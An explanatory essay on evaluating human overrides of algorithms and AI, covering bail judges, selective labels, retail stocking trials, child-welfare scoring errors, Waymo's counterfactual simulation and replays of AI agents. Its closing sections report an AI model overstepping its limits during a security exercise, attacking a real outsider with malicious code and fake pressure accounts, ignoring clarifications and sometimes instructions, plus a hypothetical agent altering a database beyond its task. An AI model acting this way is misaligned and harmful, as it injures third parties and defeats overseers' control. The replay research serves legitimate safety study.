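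*p* ≤ *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

For example, if *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 9, the judge should release anyone whose probability of misconduct is 10% or less.

Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail. This can affect the judge in two ways. The recommendation may contain information that the judge lacked, in which case the judge should adjust *p*. But the judge may also face an additional personal cost, Δ, if they release the defendant against the recommendation and misconduct follows. The judge then releases the defendant only when:

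*p* ≤ *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

If Δ = 10, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. If a defendant's probability of misconduct is 7% after the judge has taken the recommendation into account, the expected loss to society is 0.07 × 9 = 0.63 from release and 0.93 × 1 = 0.93 from jail, so the judge should override the algorithm. But the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.07 × 19 = 1.33, which is more than 0.93, so the judge follows the recommendation and jails the defendant.

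The model also allows for a penalty when someone rejects a recommended risky option and the caution proves unnecessary. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in many settings. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no criticism, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released.

As Δ rises, the judge follows the recommendation more often, and the decision depends less on what only the judge knows, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. In some cases, this leads to worse decisions than the judge would make with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend jail less often if judges are reluctant to overrule a jail recommendation. It could also output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. If judges face no extra penalty in those cases, they can use their own information freely.

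The model assumes that the penalty applies only when the override turns out badly. The experiments have not separated this explanation from a general dislike of overriding. McLaughlin and Spiess give practical reasons for the assumption. Bad results can trigger audits and malpractice claims, and departures from a recommendation are likely to draw more scrutiny. People who evaluate judges are supposed to assess their reasoning, but they know more about the outcome than the judge did. The penalty could also arise without a reviewer, if a judge compares each result with what would have happened under the recommendation and feels losses more strongly than gains.

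### Bail decisions in Kentucky

This is hard to test outside a laboratory because algorithms often provide a prediction and a recommendation together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky. Court officers there already used a checklist to classify defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and could tell the judge the result by phone. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but it did not change how officers calculated the risk.

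If recommendations only provide information, the law's recommendation should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. If recommendations also reduce the consequences judges face for being wrong, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

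Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the rate before the law. However, the law also required discussion of the risk level, so some judges might have been responding to a prediction they had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

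As another check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new from these people's risk level, but still made lenient decisions for them about 15 percentage points more often. The effort of overriding probably doesn't explain the change, because judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

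Albright suggests that judges were more willing to release people because the state legislature would take some of the blame if things went wrong. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that recommendations affect decisions, because Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Some judges may simply have accepted the legislature's view that more people should go free. Albright has also described the results more broadly, as consistent with recommendations changing the downsides of certain decisions.

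Judicial elections provide some further evidence that scrutiny matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little. But discouraging overrides isn't always harmful. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), by the same researchers, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

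Concern about how they look to others can also make people override AI too often. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an image-classification experiment in which this concern made participants follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew the AI was 85% accurate. By the paper's rough calculation, participants' own answers in those extra overrides were right only about 25% of the time, 60 percentage points below the AI's accuracy. A 60-point loss in 4.5% of cases would reduce overall accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which matches the drop in their performance.

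## How an override removes the evidence needed to judge it

In the image-classification experiment, the researchers knew what each picture showed, so they could calculate how often the participants' overrides were right. When a judge jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice, nobody can check the override this way. The defendant is held until trial, so nobody learns whether they would have committed a crime or missed court if released.

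This is the selective labels problem, in which researchers see the true answer only for cases that went one way. Four invented defendants show how it works:

| Defendant | Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Misconduct before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | Release | No |
| Ben | Detain | Release | Yes |
| Carl | Release | Detain | Never seen |
| Dina | Detain | Detain | Never seen |

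The judge overrode the algorithm by releasing Ben and detaining Carl. Ben's release went wrong, and a newspaper might report it. Detaining Carl could have been just as bad a mistake, but no evidence of it will ever appear.

Overrides like Carl's are common. In the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, slightly more than half of the overrides were detentions.

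Judges respond to things the algorithm doesn't record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so detained defendants may not have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that Stevenson and Doleac assumed the two groups would behave alike to fill in the missing outcomes in a study of sentencing in Virginia.

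Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 60 and detains 40. Six of the 60 released (10%) commit misconduct, so this method predicts that four of the 40 detained would have done so too. The true number might be 20 if the judge detained those 40 because they had threatened witnesses, or four if the judge disliked their clothes. The court's data would look the same in both cases, although the judge's overrides were much better in the first.

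### When the AI can still be scored

Some overrides still allow people to find out whether the AI was right. This depends on whether the override changes the event the AI predicted and whether anyone checks what happened afterwards.

| Override | What happens next | Can anyone score the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager raises a sales forecast | Customers buy as much as they want | Yes |
| A doctor rejects a diagnosis but orders a follow-up scan | The scan shows whether the patient was ill | Yes |
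| A doctor rejects a diagnosis and sends the patient home | The patient is ill or well, but nobody checks | Only if someone checks later |
| A safety driver brakes | The car never does what it was about to do | No |
| A judge detains a defendant | The defendant has no chance to miss court or reoffend | No |
| A supervisor shuts down an AI agent | The agent never takes its next step | No |

A hospital can recover some of the missing evidence by scanning a random sample of the patients doctors sent home. After a safety driver brakes, however, no later test of the road or the pedestrian can show what the car would have done.

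An override can make even a forecast partly uncheckable. If the software predicts sales of 100 units and the manager orders 150, the shop will learn how many units customers wanted, as long as it doesn't sell out. If the manager orders 50 and they all sell, the shop knows only that demand was at least 50.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of a car parts retailer whose managers overrode the software's stocking recommendations about 48% of the time. The researchers judged that the managers probably shouldn't have made about four in five of these overrides (38% of all decisions). In another 10% of decisions, the managers accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved.

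Some stores had independent owners, who were reluctant to spend cash on stock and also put pressure on the managers. The managers' overrides reduced stock 37% of the time at these stores, compared with 7% at company-owned stores. The researchers concluded that many of the rejected parts would probably have sold, but they couldn't be certain because a store can't sell a part it doesn't stock.

### A supervisor who never finds out

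Missing evidence also affects the operator, who has to decide how far to trust the machine next time. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled a supervisor who faces the same kind of decision again and again, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Each round has three steps:

1. The machine recommends acting or not acting, and the supervisor forms a separate opinion.
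2. The supervisor combines the two and acts if the probability that action is needed reaches a threshold. The more they believe that the machine is better than they are, the more weight they give its recommendation.
3. If the supervisor acts, they learn whether action was needed and update their belief about the machine. If they don't act, they learn nothing and their belief stays the same.

The machine is either better or worse than the supervisor, and its accuracy never changes. The supervisor starts with some probability that the machine is better and updates it using Bayes' rule. After each action, the supervisor multiplies the odds that the machine is better by how likely a better machine was to make that recommendation, given the truth, divided by how likely a worse machine was to make it.

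For example, suppose 10% of patients have cancer and a biopsy is worth doing if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. The doctor alone detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients. A better machine detects 90% and clears 90%, while a worse one detects 60% and clears 70%. The doctor then updates as follows:

| Biopsy result | Machine's recommendation | Effect on the odds that the machine is better |
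|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Biopsy | Multiply by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 |
| Healthy | Biopsy | Multiply by 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 |
| Cancer | No biopsy | Multiply by 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 |
| Healthy | No biopsy | Multiply by 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 |

A doctor who is more than about 64% sure that the machine is better than they are will follow all its recommendations. If it really is better, then out of 1,000 patients it recommends a biopsy for 90 of the 100 who have cancer and 90 of the 900 who don't. Each correct recommendation multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is better by 1.5 and each false alarm divides them by three, so one of each halves the odds. The doctor gradually loses confidence in the machine even though it is better. Most of the evidence in its favour would come from the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, but nobody gives them a biopsy.

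When the doctor's confidence in the machine is between about 55% and 64%, they order a biopsy if either they or the machine suspects cancer. Below about 55%, they go back to relying on their own judgment. They then biopsy some patients whom the machine cleared, most of whom turn out to be healthy. This restores the doctor's confidence in the machine, so they start following it again, see too many false alarms and lose confidence once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends.

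It happens when the machine is better but action is rarely needed. While the doctor follows the machine, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per patient is:

*p* × *s* × ln(*s*_B/*s*_W) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × ln(*f*_B/*f*_W)

Here *p* is the share of patients who have cancer, *s* is the share of cancers the machine detects, and *f* is the share of healthy patients for whom it gives a false alarm. The subscripts B and W stand for a better and a worse machine, and *s* and *f* without a subscript belong to the machine in use. When the better machine is in use, the sum in this example is zero at a *p* of about 23%. If *p* is higher than that, the doctor eventually becomes certain that the machine is better; otherwise, the doctor never settles on a view.

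The opposite mistake can happen when action is usually needed and the machine is worse. Suppose 70% of a clinic's patients have a tumour, an operation is worth doing only if the chance of a tumour is at least 70%, and the doctor finds out the truth only by operating. Out of 1,000 patients, a doctor who follows the worse machine operates on 420 who have tumours and 90 who don't. Because the 420 successes outweigh the 90 false alarms, and the 280 tumours the machine missed stay hidden, the doctor becomes more confident in the machine.

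A doctor who trusted the machine less would operate on some of those 280 patients, discover the misses and probably reject it. The doctor could therefore become certain of either answer, depending partly on luck in the early cases. In this example, the doctor can reach the wrong answer whenever more than about 58% of patients have tumours.

Being more suspicious doesn't reliably help. De Véricourt and Gurkan also considered supervisors who give the machine's errors too much weight. If this bias is strong enough, the supervisor will always recognize a worse machine, but will also become certain that a better machine is worse.

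Finding out the truth in every case, whether or not the supervisor acts, solves the problem. So does using the information in the unchecked cases. In the biopsy example, a better machine recommends 180 biopsies per 1,000 patients and a worse one recommends 330, so the doctor could tell them apart by counting recommendations.

The model is mathematical and doesn't show how often real supervisors get stuck. It also leaves out missed tumours that are found later. But it shows that someone who keeps overriding a good machine isn't necessarily prejudiced against it. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, emphasises this point.

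A safety driver who takes over doesn't see whether the software would have handled the situation. A nervous driver who takes over at every difficult moment will see the software handle only the easy ones, and may never have reason to become less nervous.

### Ignoring some overrides at random

An organisation can learn more by grading many overrides together. The most direct way is to choose at random which overrides take effect and which are ignored, then compare the results.

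*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. The company's software identified poorly selling products and recommended removing them from particular stores. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company wanted to know whether the buyers were acting out of pride or had information the software lacked.

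For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. A product that a buyer wanted to keep stayed on the shelf in some stores and was removed from others, so the researchers could observe both outcomes, although never in the same store.

The stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit. The overrides increased profit by more than 23% for products new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

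The researchers' explanation is that new products have no sales history for the software to learn from, while buyers can ask other people about them. Car dealerships handle most repairs during a new car's warranty and get their parts directly from manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore know early which parts are wearing out, and buyers often talk to the manufacturers. The study in FM magazine also found that managers' judgment was more valuable for new products.

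The main assumption is that the two groups of stores were alike apart from the overrides, which random selection makes likely. The result could still mislead if customers who couldn't find a part in one store bought it in another, or if buyers took less care once they knew some of their decisions wouldn't count. The comparison also measures only profit.

A randomised trial doesn't always show whether overrides were correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on the first randomised field trial of an algorithm's advice to judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the advice followed it 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not receive it. This shows that the advice made little difference to errors overall, but not whether the judges were right to reject it in the other 30% of cases.

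Researchers cannot ethically ignore a random half of safety drivers' attempts to brake. To study such dangerous decisions, they have to look for situations in which chance has already had a similar effect.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault created one such situation. When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave these workers a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If a case scores 18 or more for the predicted risk that a child will be taken into care, the tool labels it a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

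The county later found that the tool had calculated some scores from faulty data. Database searches sometimes returned zero when they should have found a record, such as a previous welfare case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the scores workers had seen were the same or close, but some were far too low or too high.

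If workers had followed the tool blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have led to investigations equally often, whether or not the score was right. Instead, the workers seem to have noticed many of the errors:

| Score or label the worker saw | Was it right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Right or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory | All cases, right or wrong | 66% |
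| Mandatory | Wrong | 57% |

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a case should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the score was more than 12 points too low. But they also investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the label.

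De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they could hear the call and look up the original records, which often contained information the tool had missed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so new staff who have always had a score might not do as well. The result is an exception to Green's conclusion that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably.

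This design assumes that the recalculated score is a better guide to risk than the one the worker saw. That is plausible because the recalculation corrects a known fault, but the corrected score is still only a prediction. Some inputs also changed because of later developments in the case, such as the identification of someone else as the person responsible for the abuse, so the recalculated score may include a little information that nobody had at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

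The outcomes of the investigated cases provide a partial check. Among those with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had picked out families who needed help. However, selective labels affect this evidence too, because social workers did not visit the families whose cases the call workers turned down.

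### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Bail decisions offer another natural experiment, because some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases more of them, the more lenient judge's cases show how some of the defendants the stricter judge detained might have behaved if released.

Angelova and colleagues used this idea to evaluate judges' overrides. They examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large city between October 2016 and March 2020. Defendants arrested at the same place and time had roughly the same chance of seeing any given judge on duty.

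Without this information, the data could hardly narrow down how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could be as high as 98% if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, or as low as 0% if all of them would have.

A simple comparison of misconduct rates would also fail to separate skill from caution, since a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

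To answer this, they needed to know how all of those low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released, including those whom judges detained. For each judge, they plotted the share of the group the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the trend to a judge who released everyone. For instance, if judges who released 80% of the group saw 12% misconduct and those who released 90% saw 13%, the trend would point to 14% for a judge who released them all.

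In the actual data, the predicted misconduct rate was 13.8% if judges released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if they released every defendant. The rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges chose to release, so on average their choices were worse than releasing people at random.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. In this comparison, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than random selection. Luck doesn't seem to explain all of the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

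The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct, so the judges seem to have overreacted to a single case.

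Besides near-random assignment of cases, the method has two main assumptions. One is that the trend continues beyond the judges in the data. This seems reasonable here because many judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk groups. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

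The other assumption is that judges try only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but some judges may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent with their children. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

Judges don't always do worse than algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a widely used risk tool made more errors than judges working alone, because it recommended cash bail too often. Whether judges' overrides help therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the judges.

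### Single cases and rare harms

All three designs produce averages, which can help an organisation decide when to allow overrides or whom to train. The car parts retailer, for instance, might let buyers overrule the software only on new products. But an average cannot show whether a particular override was necessary, beneficial or justified, because the quality of a judge's decisions varies from case to case. Even one of the worst judges can notice a threat that the algorithm missed.

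The same override can also belong to several groups with different averages. When a buyer insists on keeping a new brake sensor in stock, the decision belongs both to the retailer's overrides as a whole, which lost money on average, and to its overrides on new products, which made money. The second average is more relevant, but a reviewer could keep narrowing the group to new electrical parts, then to new sensors in cold towns, until only this decision was left and there was nothing to average.

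A reviewer can still use an average as a starting point. If a buyer's overrides on new products usually succeed, the reviewer has reason to expect the next one to be sensible. But the average shouldn't outweigh clear evidence about what the buyer knew in the case under review.

Averages are least useful when the harm is rare and severe. In Angelova and colleagues' study, each judge had about 610 cases and roughly 15% of released defendants committed misconduct, yet the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well each had done.

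In the pedestrian case, braking had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the pedestrian. Suppose a company tried to measure that chance by ignoring safety drivers' attempts to brake in similar situations. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pedestrian hit, it would have to ignore about 3,000 attempts, and on average its cars would hit three people.

No company could run that experiment, so companies that want to know what a particular override prevented usually simulate the event. When a simulation can't settle the question, a reviewer may be able to give only a range for the probability that the override prevented the harm.

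## How counterfactual simulation reconstructs what the AI would have done

After a driver takes over from a driver-assistance system, the car's records show what the driver did and where everyone went. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that such data do not establish how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on.

Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened without the override. Schwall and colleagues described Waymo's version of the method in 2020.

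### Waymo's method, step by step

In an example from Waymo, a test car's software detects a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing and starts to slow down while another vehicle is following. The safety driver decides that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. This is the reverse of the earlier pedestrian case. A reviewer might want to know whether the vehicle behind would have hit the test car if the safety driver had not taken over.

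The method has five steps:

1. Restore the car's state. The simulation starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration before the disengagement, along with the data its sensors recorded.
2. Run the self-driving software for the next few seconds. In the example, the simulated car slows significantly for the pedestrian and then carries on.
3. Compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the two never overlap, there is no simulated contact.
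4. If they do overlap, consider whether the other road user would have reacted. Replace the recorded path with the output of a model of how people try to avoid collisions, then check again.
5. Grade any remaining contact by how likely it is to injure someone, based on what the car hits or what hits it, the speed and the angle.

The fourth step is needed because the third can produce false collisions. In the real event, the safety driver sped up again, so the driver behind had no reason to slow down. If the simulation copies the recorded path of the vehicle behind, that vehicle may run straight through the slowing test car.

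Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 13 metres per second (about 29 mph), 15 metres apart, and the simulated test car brakes at 3 metres per second squared until it reaches 4 metres per second. If the vehicle behind stays on its recorded path, it reaches the test car after just over three seconds. But if its driver starts braking after one second, at 4 metres per second squared, the gap never falls below about 9 metres. If the driver takes two and a half seconds to react, the vehicles collide at a relative speed of about 13 mph.

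The result can therefore depend on how people's reactions are modelled. In Waymo's models, people react when events depart from what they expected, such as when the vehicle in front brakes, and there is a limit to how hard they can brake or steer. Waymo calibrated the models with data from real collisions and near misses, and uses different models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

For the published results, Waymo ran the software version that was in the car at the time. Engineers had used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions, so testing a later version on the same events would have made the software look better than it was. A reviewer of an override also needs the old version because that is what the safety driver was supervising.

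The simulation also has to start at the right moment. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out that a recorded disengagement may follow the driver's input, a cancellation or the system switching itself off, and that the timestamps do not always show which. If the system switched itself off, there may have been no override to review. A simulation that starts after the driver has begun to brake includes part of the override it is supposed to remove.

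### What Waymo found

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a safety driver on board. They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car:

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no air bag expected to go off | 1 | 8 |
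| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, air bag went off or expected to | 3 | 5 |
| More severe | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In two of the 29 events with simulated contact, the safety driver took over but a real collision happened anyway. The simulated collision without the takeover was moderately worse in both cases, so Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version. A reviewer with only the crash reports might have blamed the safety drivers for takeovers that had probably helped.

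Contact can occur in a simulation even when the software drives well. Late one night, a vehicle in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo car, and the safety driver took over. In the simulation, the software stopped the car completely, but the other vehicle still hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If so, the override was necessary even though the software had done nothing wrong.

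In four other events, a driver tried to pass a Waymo car on the right as it slowed to turn right with its indicator on. The safety driver took over each time. In the simulations, the software went ahead with the turn and the vehicles collided.

Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. This figure covers every disengagement, and most have nothing to do with safety. A safety driver might take over at the end of a shift, for example. The figure therefore doesn't show that safety drivers almost always take over needlessly.

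If 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of all disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. Suppose there were 30,000, and that all the simulated contacts followed takeovers made for safety. If safety drivers made 3,000 such takeovers, about 1% of them prevented a contact or made one less severe. If they made only 100, the share was 29%. Both possibilities fit the published figure, so we can't tell from it how many safety overrides were needless. Even a 1% chance of preventing a serious crash could justify a takeover that causes only a jolt.

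### An explicit alternative

Without a simulation, the reviewer has to imagine what the AI would have done, and may imagine it differently depending on the result. In the pedestrian case, a manager who knows about the neck injury might picture the software driving safely past. After the uneventful stop, the same manager might picture the car hitting the pedestrian.

A simulation would start from the same second in both versions, with the same sensor data and software. Where the driver behind was looking doesn't affect whether the simulated car hits the pedestrian. So if the pedestrian moves the same way in both versions, the reviewer should get the same answer about whether the braking was necessary, whether or not anyone was hurt.

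The simulation also requires the reviewer to choose values for things people usually leave vague, such as how quickly a pedestrian reacts to an approaching car. A safety driver who disagrees with a value can ask for another run with a different one and see whether the answer changes. This makes the simulation much easier to challenge than a manager's feeling that the car "would have been fine".

A simulation can produce the same result on every run and still be wrong. Its result is relevant only to whether the override was necessary or beneficial, not to whether it was justified.

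### How companies and researchers use simulation now

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates scenes as well as replaying them (Waymo, 2026). It produces artificial camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments.

Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene work badly when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because the real car recorded no views from there. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing views with predictions. Waymo's example of a "what if" question is whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. A reviewer could similarly ask whether a car could safely have continued if its safety driver had not braked.

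Simulation can also estimate what a human would have done in the AI's place. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) adds that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and that Waymo later reported minor injuries.

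No human overrode the AI in Santa Monica, so its actions were on record, and Waymo used a model to estimate what a human driver would have done. The comparison suggests that a human driver would not have prevented the collision and would probably have made it worse. As in Mountain View, Waymo built the model and had an interest in the result.

Other researchers use disengagements to improve driving software. *DRARL* (2025) takes cases from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, including one where another vehicle suddenly overtakes on a road with one lane in each direction. It separates takeovers that reveal a fault in the software's driving decisions from casual ones and from those with another cause, such as rubbish on the road that the perception system missed. Sorting takeovers this way would make a figure like Waymo's 99.9% much more informative.

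A company could also estimate a probability instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A patent by Tien, Freeman and colleagues, *Safety Measurement for a Counterfactual Risk in Autonomous Vehicle Driving*, describes a machine learning model that does this. The model uses data from around the time of a takeover to project what would have happened if the human had not taken over, and outputs the probability of a collision.

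Predictions like these are hard to check because a real drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore tests them in CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same world repeatedly. The researchers first record a drive that includes an event, such as a car pulling out of a side street. They then change only how the test car drives and repeat everything else exactly, which shows what the model should have predicted. For reference, they also run the new driving without the event. This test can expose a model that predicts badly in simulation, but a good score doesn't guarantee accuracy on a real street.

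### One run or many

Waymo's 2020 results came from models that give one fixed reaction to each situation. In the example with the vehicle behind, the models would have produced the same outcome every time, either a collision or a safe stop, although real drivers' reaction times vary.

*A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a counterfactual as a range of possible events. If the simulation includes randomness, such as in how people behave, researchers can run it many times and estimate the probability of a collision from the share of runs that have one. Without randomness, every run is the same, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

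Zanardi and colleagues also vary how badly other road users behave. For example, they ask what would happen if the driver behind were looking at a phone when the car braked, and then if that driver looked for a little longer. They define the counterfactual safety margin as the smallest lapse that gives a collision more than a negligible probability.

A reviewer could use this idea to examine the override itself. In the pedestrian case, suppose hard braking would have led to a collision if the driver behind had looked away for just half a second. Braking was then risky, and the safety driver might have been able to tell from how close the car behind was. If a collision required the driver behind to look away for three seconds, the safety driver was more clearly unlucky. The reviewer can estimate the same risk for the uneventful stop.

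Regulators and insurers often cannot run a company's software. Zanardi and colleagues suggest simulating both a car that doesn't react to the other road user and one that reacts as well as possible. A regulator could apply the same approach to an override. If even the unresponsive car would have avoided a collision, the override probably wasn't necessary. If even the best possible reaction would have ended in a collision, the software could not have avoided one. If the best possible reaction would have avoided a collision but the unresponsive car would not, the regulator needs to know more about the software.

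### Replaying an AI agent

A reviewer can do the equivalent for an AI agent by loading the instructions, messages, tool calls and results saved up to the point of the override, then letting the same version of the model continue. The agent also needs something to work on, which could be a copy of the original files and databases or another program that generates realistic replies to its tool calls. Connecting it to the real systems could cause the harm that the override prevented.

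Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an agent may act differently each time it restarts from the same point. The reviewer therefore has to run it many times to get a distribution of continuations.

Suppose a programmer interrupts a coding agent as it starts to alter a database it had no reason to touch. A reviewer restores a copy of the database and restarts the agent 100 times. In 30 runs it overwrites customers' addresses, in 60 it makes a harmless change, and in 10 it stops to ask for permission. The interruption therefore had about a 30% chance of preventing the damage. A single run would most likely have produced a harmless change, and the interruption would have looked like a mistake.

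The 30% describes how the agent tends to behave, which the programmer may not have known, so it doesn't settle whether the interruption was justified.

A small number of runs can miss a rare action. If an agent does something harmful 11% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 25 runs will all be harmless. A reviewer who wants to rule out a rare but disastrous action needs far more runs than one who wants to know what the agent usually does.

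### The AI Security Institute's replays

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a study that replayed a real incident. That July, AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

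AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The replays start from an earlier point, when nobody had intervened, so they provide evidence about the model's conduct rather than about a human override. But the same method could help someone reviewing an override.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a summary of the task so far instead of the full record. Agents on long tasks often rely on such summaries because the whole history would be too long for the model to handle at once. A simulator with no internet access supplied the replies to the model's tool calls, so the replays could not affect anyone.

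The original summary misleadingly described real people as simulated. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral language, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating, for example, that the target was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They ran Mythos 5 at each of nine levels of clarification, 25 times per level, for a total of 225 runs. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the situation.

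With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But its rate of attack did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Several other models also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, though this may be partly because it more often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test.

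These results show why a reviewer should run an agent forward and not just question it. A reviewer who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would be harmful could have received the right answer and wrongly concluded that the model would have stopped on its own.

A replay's result can depend on where it starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 original runs. In the replays, which began when the model was about to submit the malicious code, it almost always continued unless told not to. A reviewer who restarted an agent from the beginning of its task could therefore badly underestimate the danger at the moment a supervisor stepped in.

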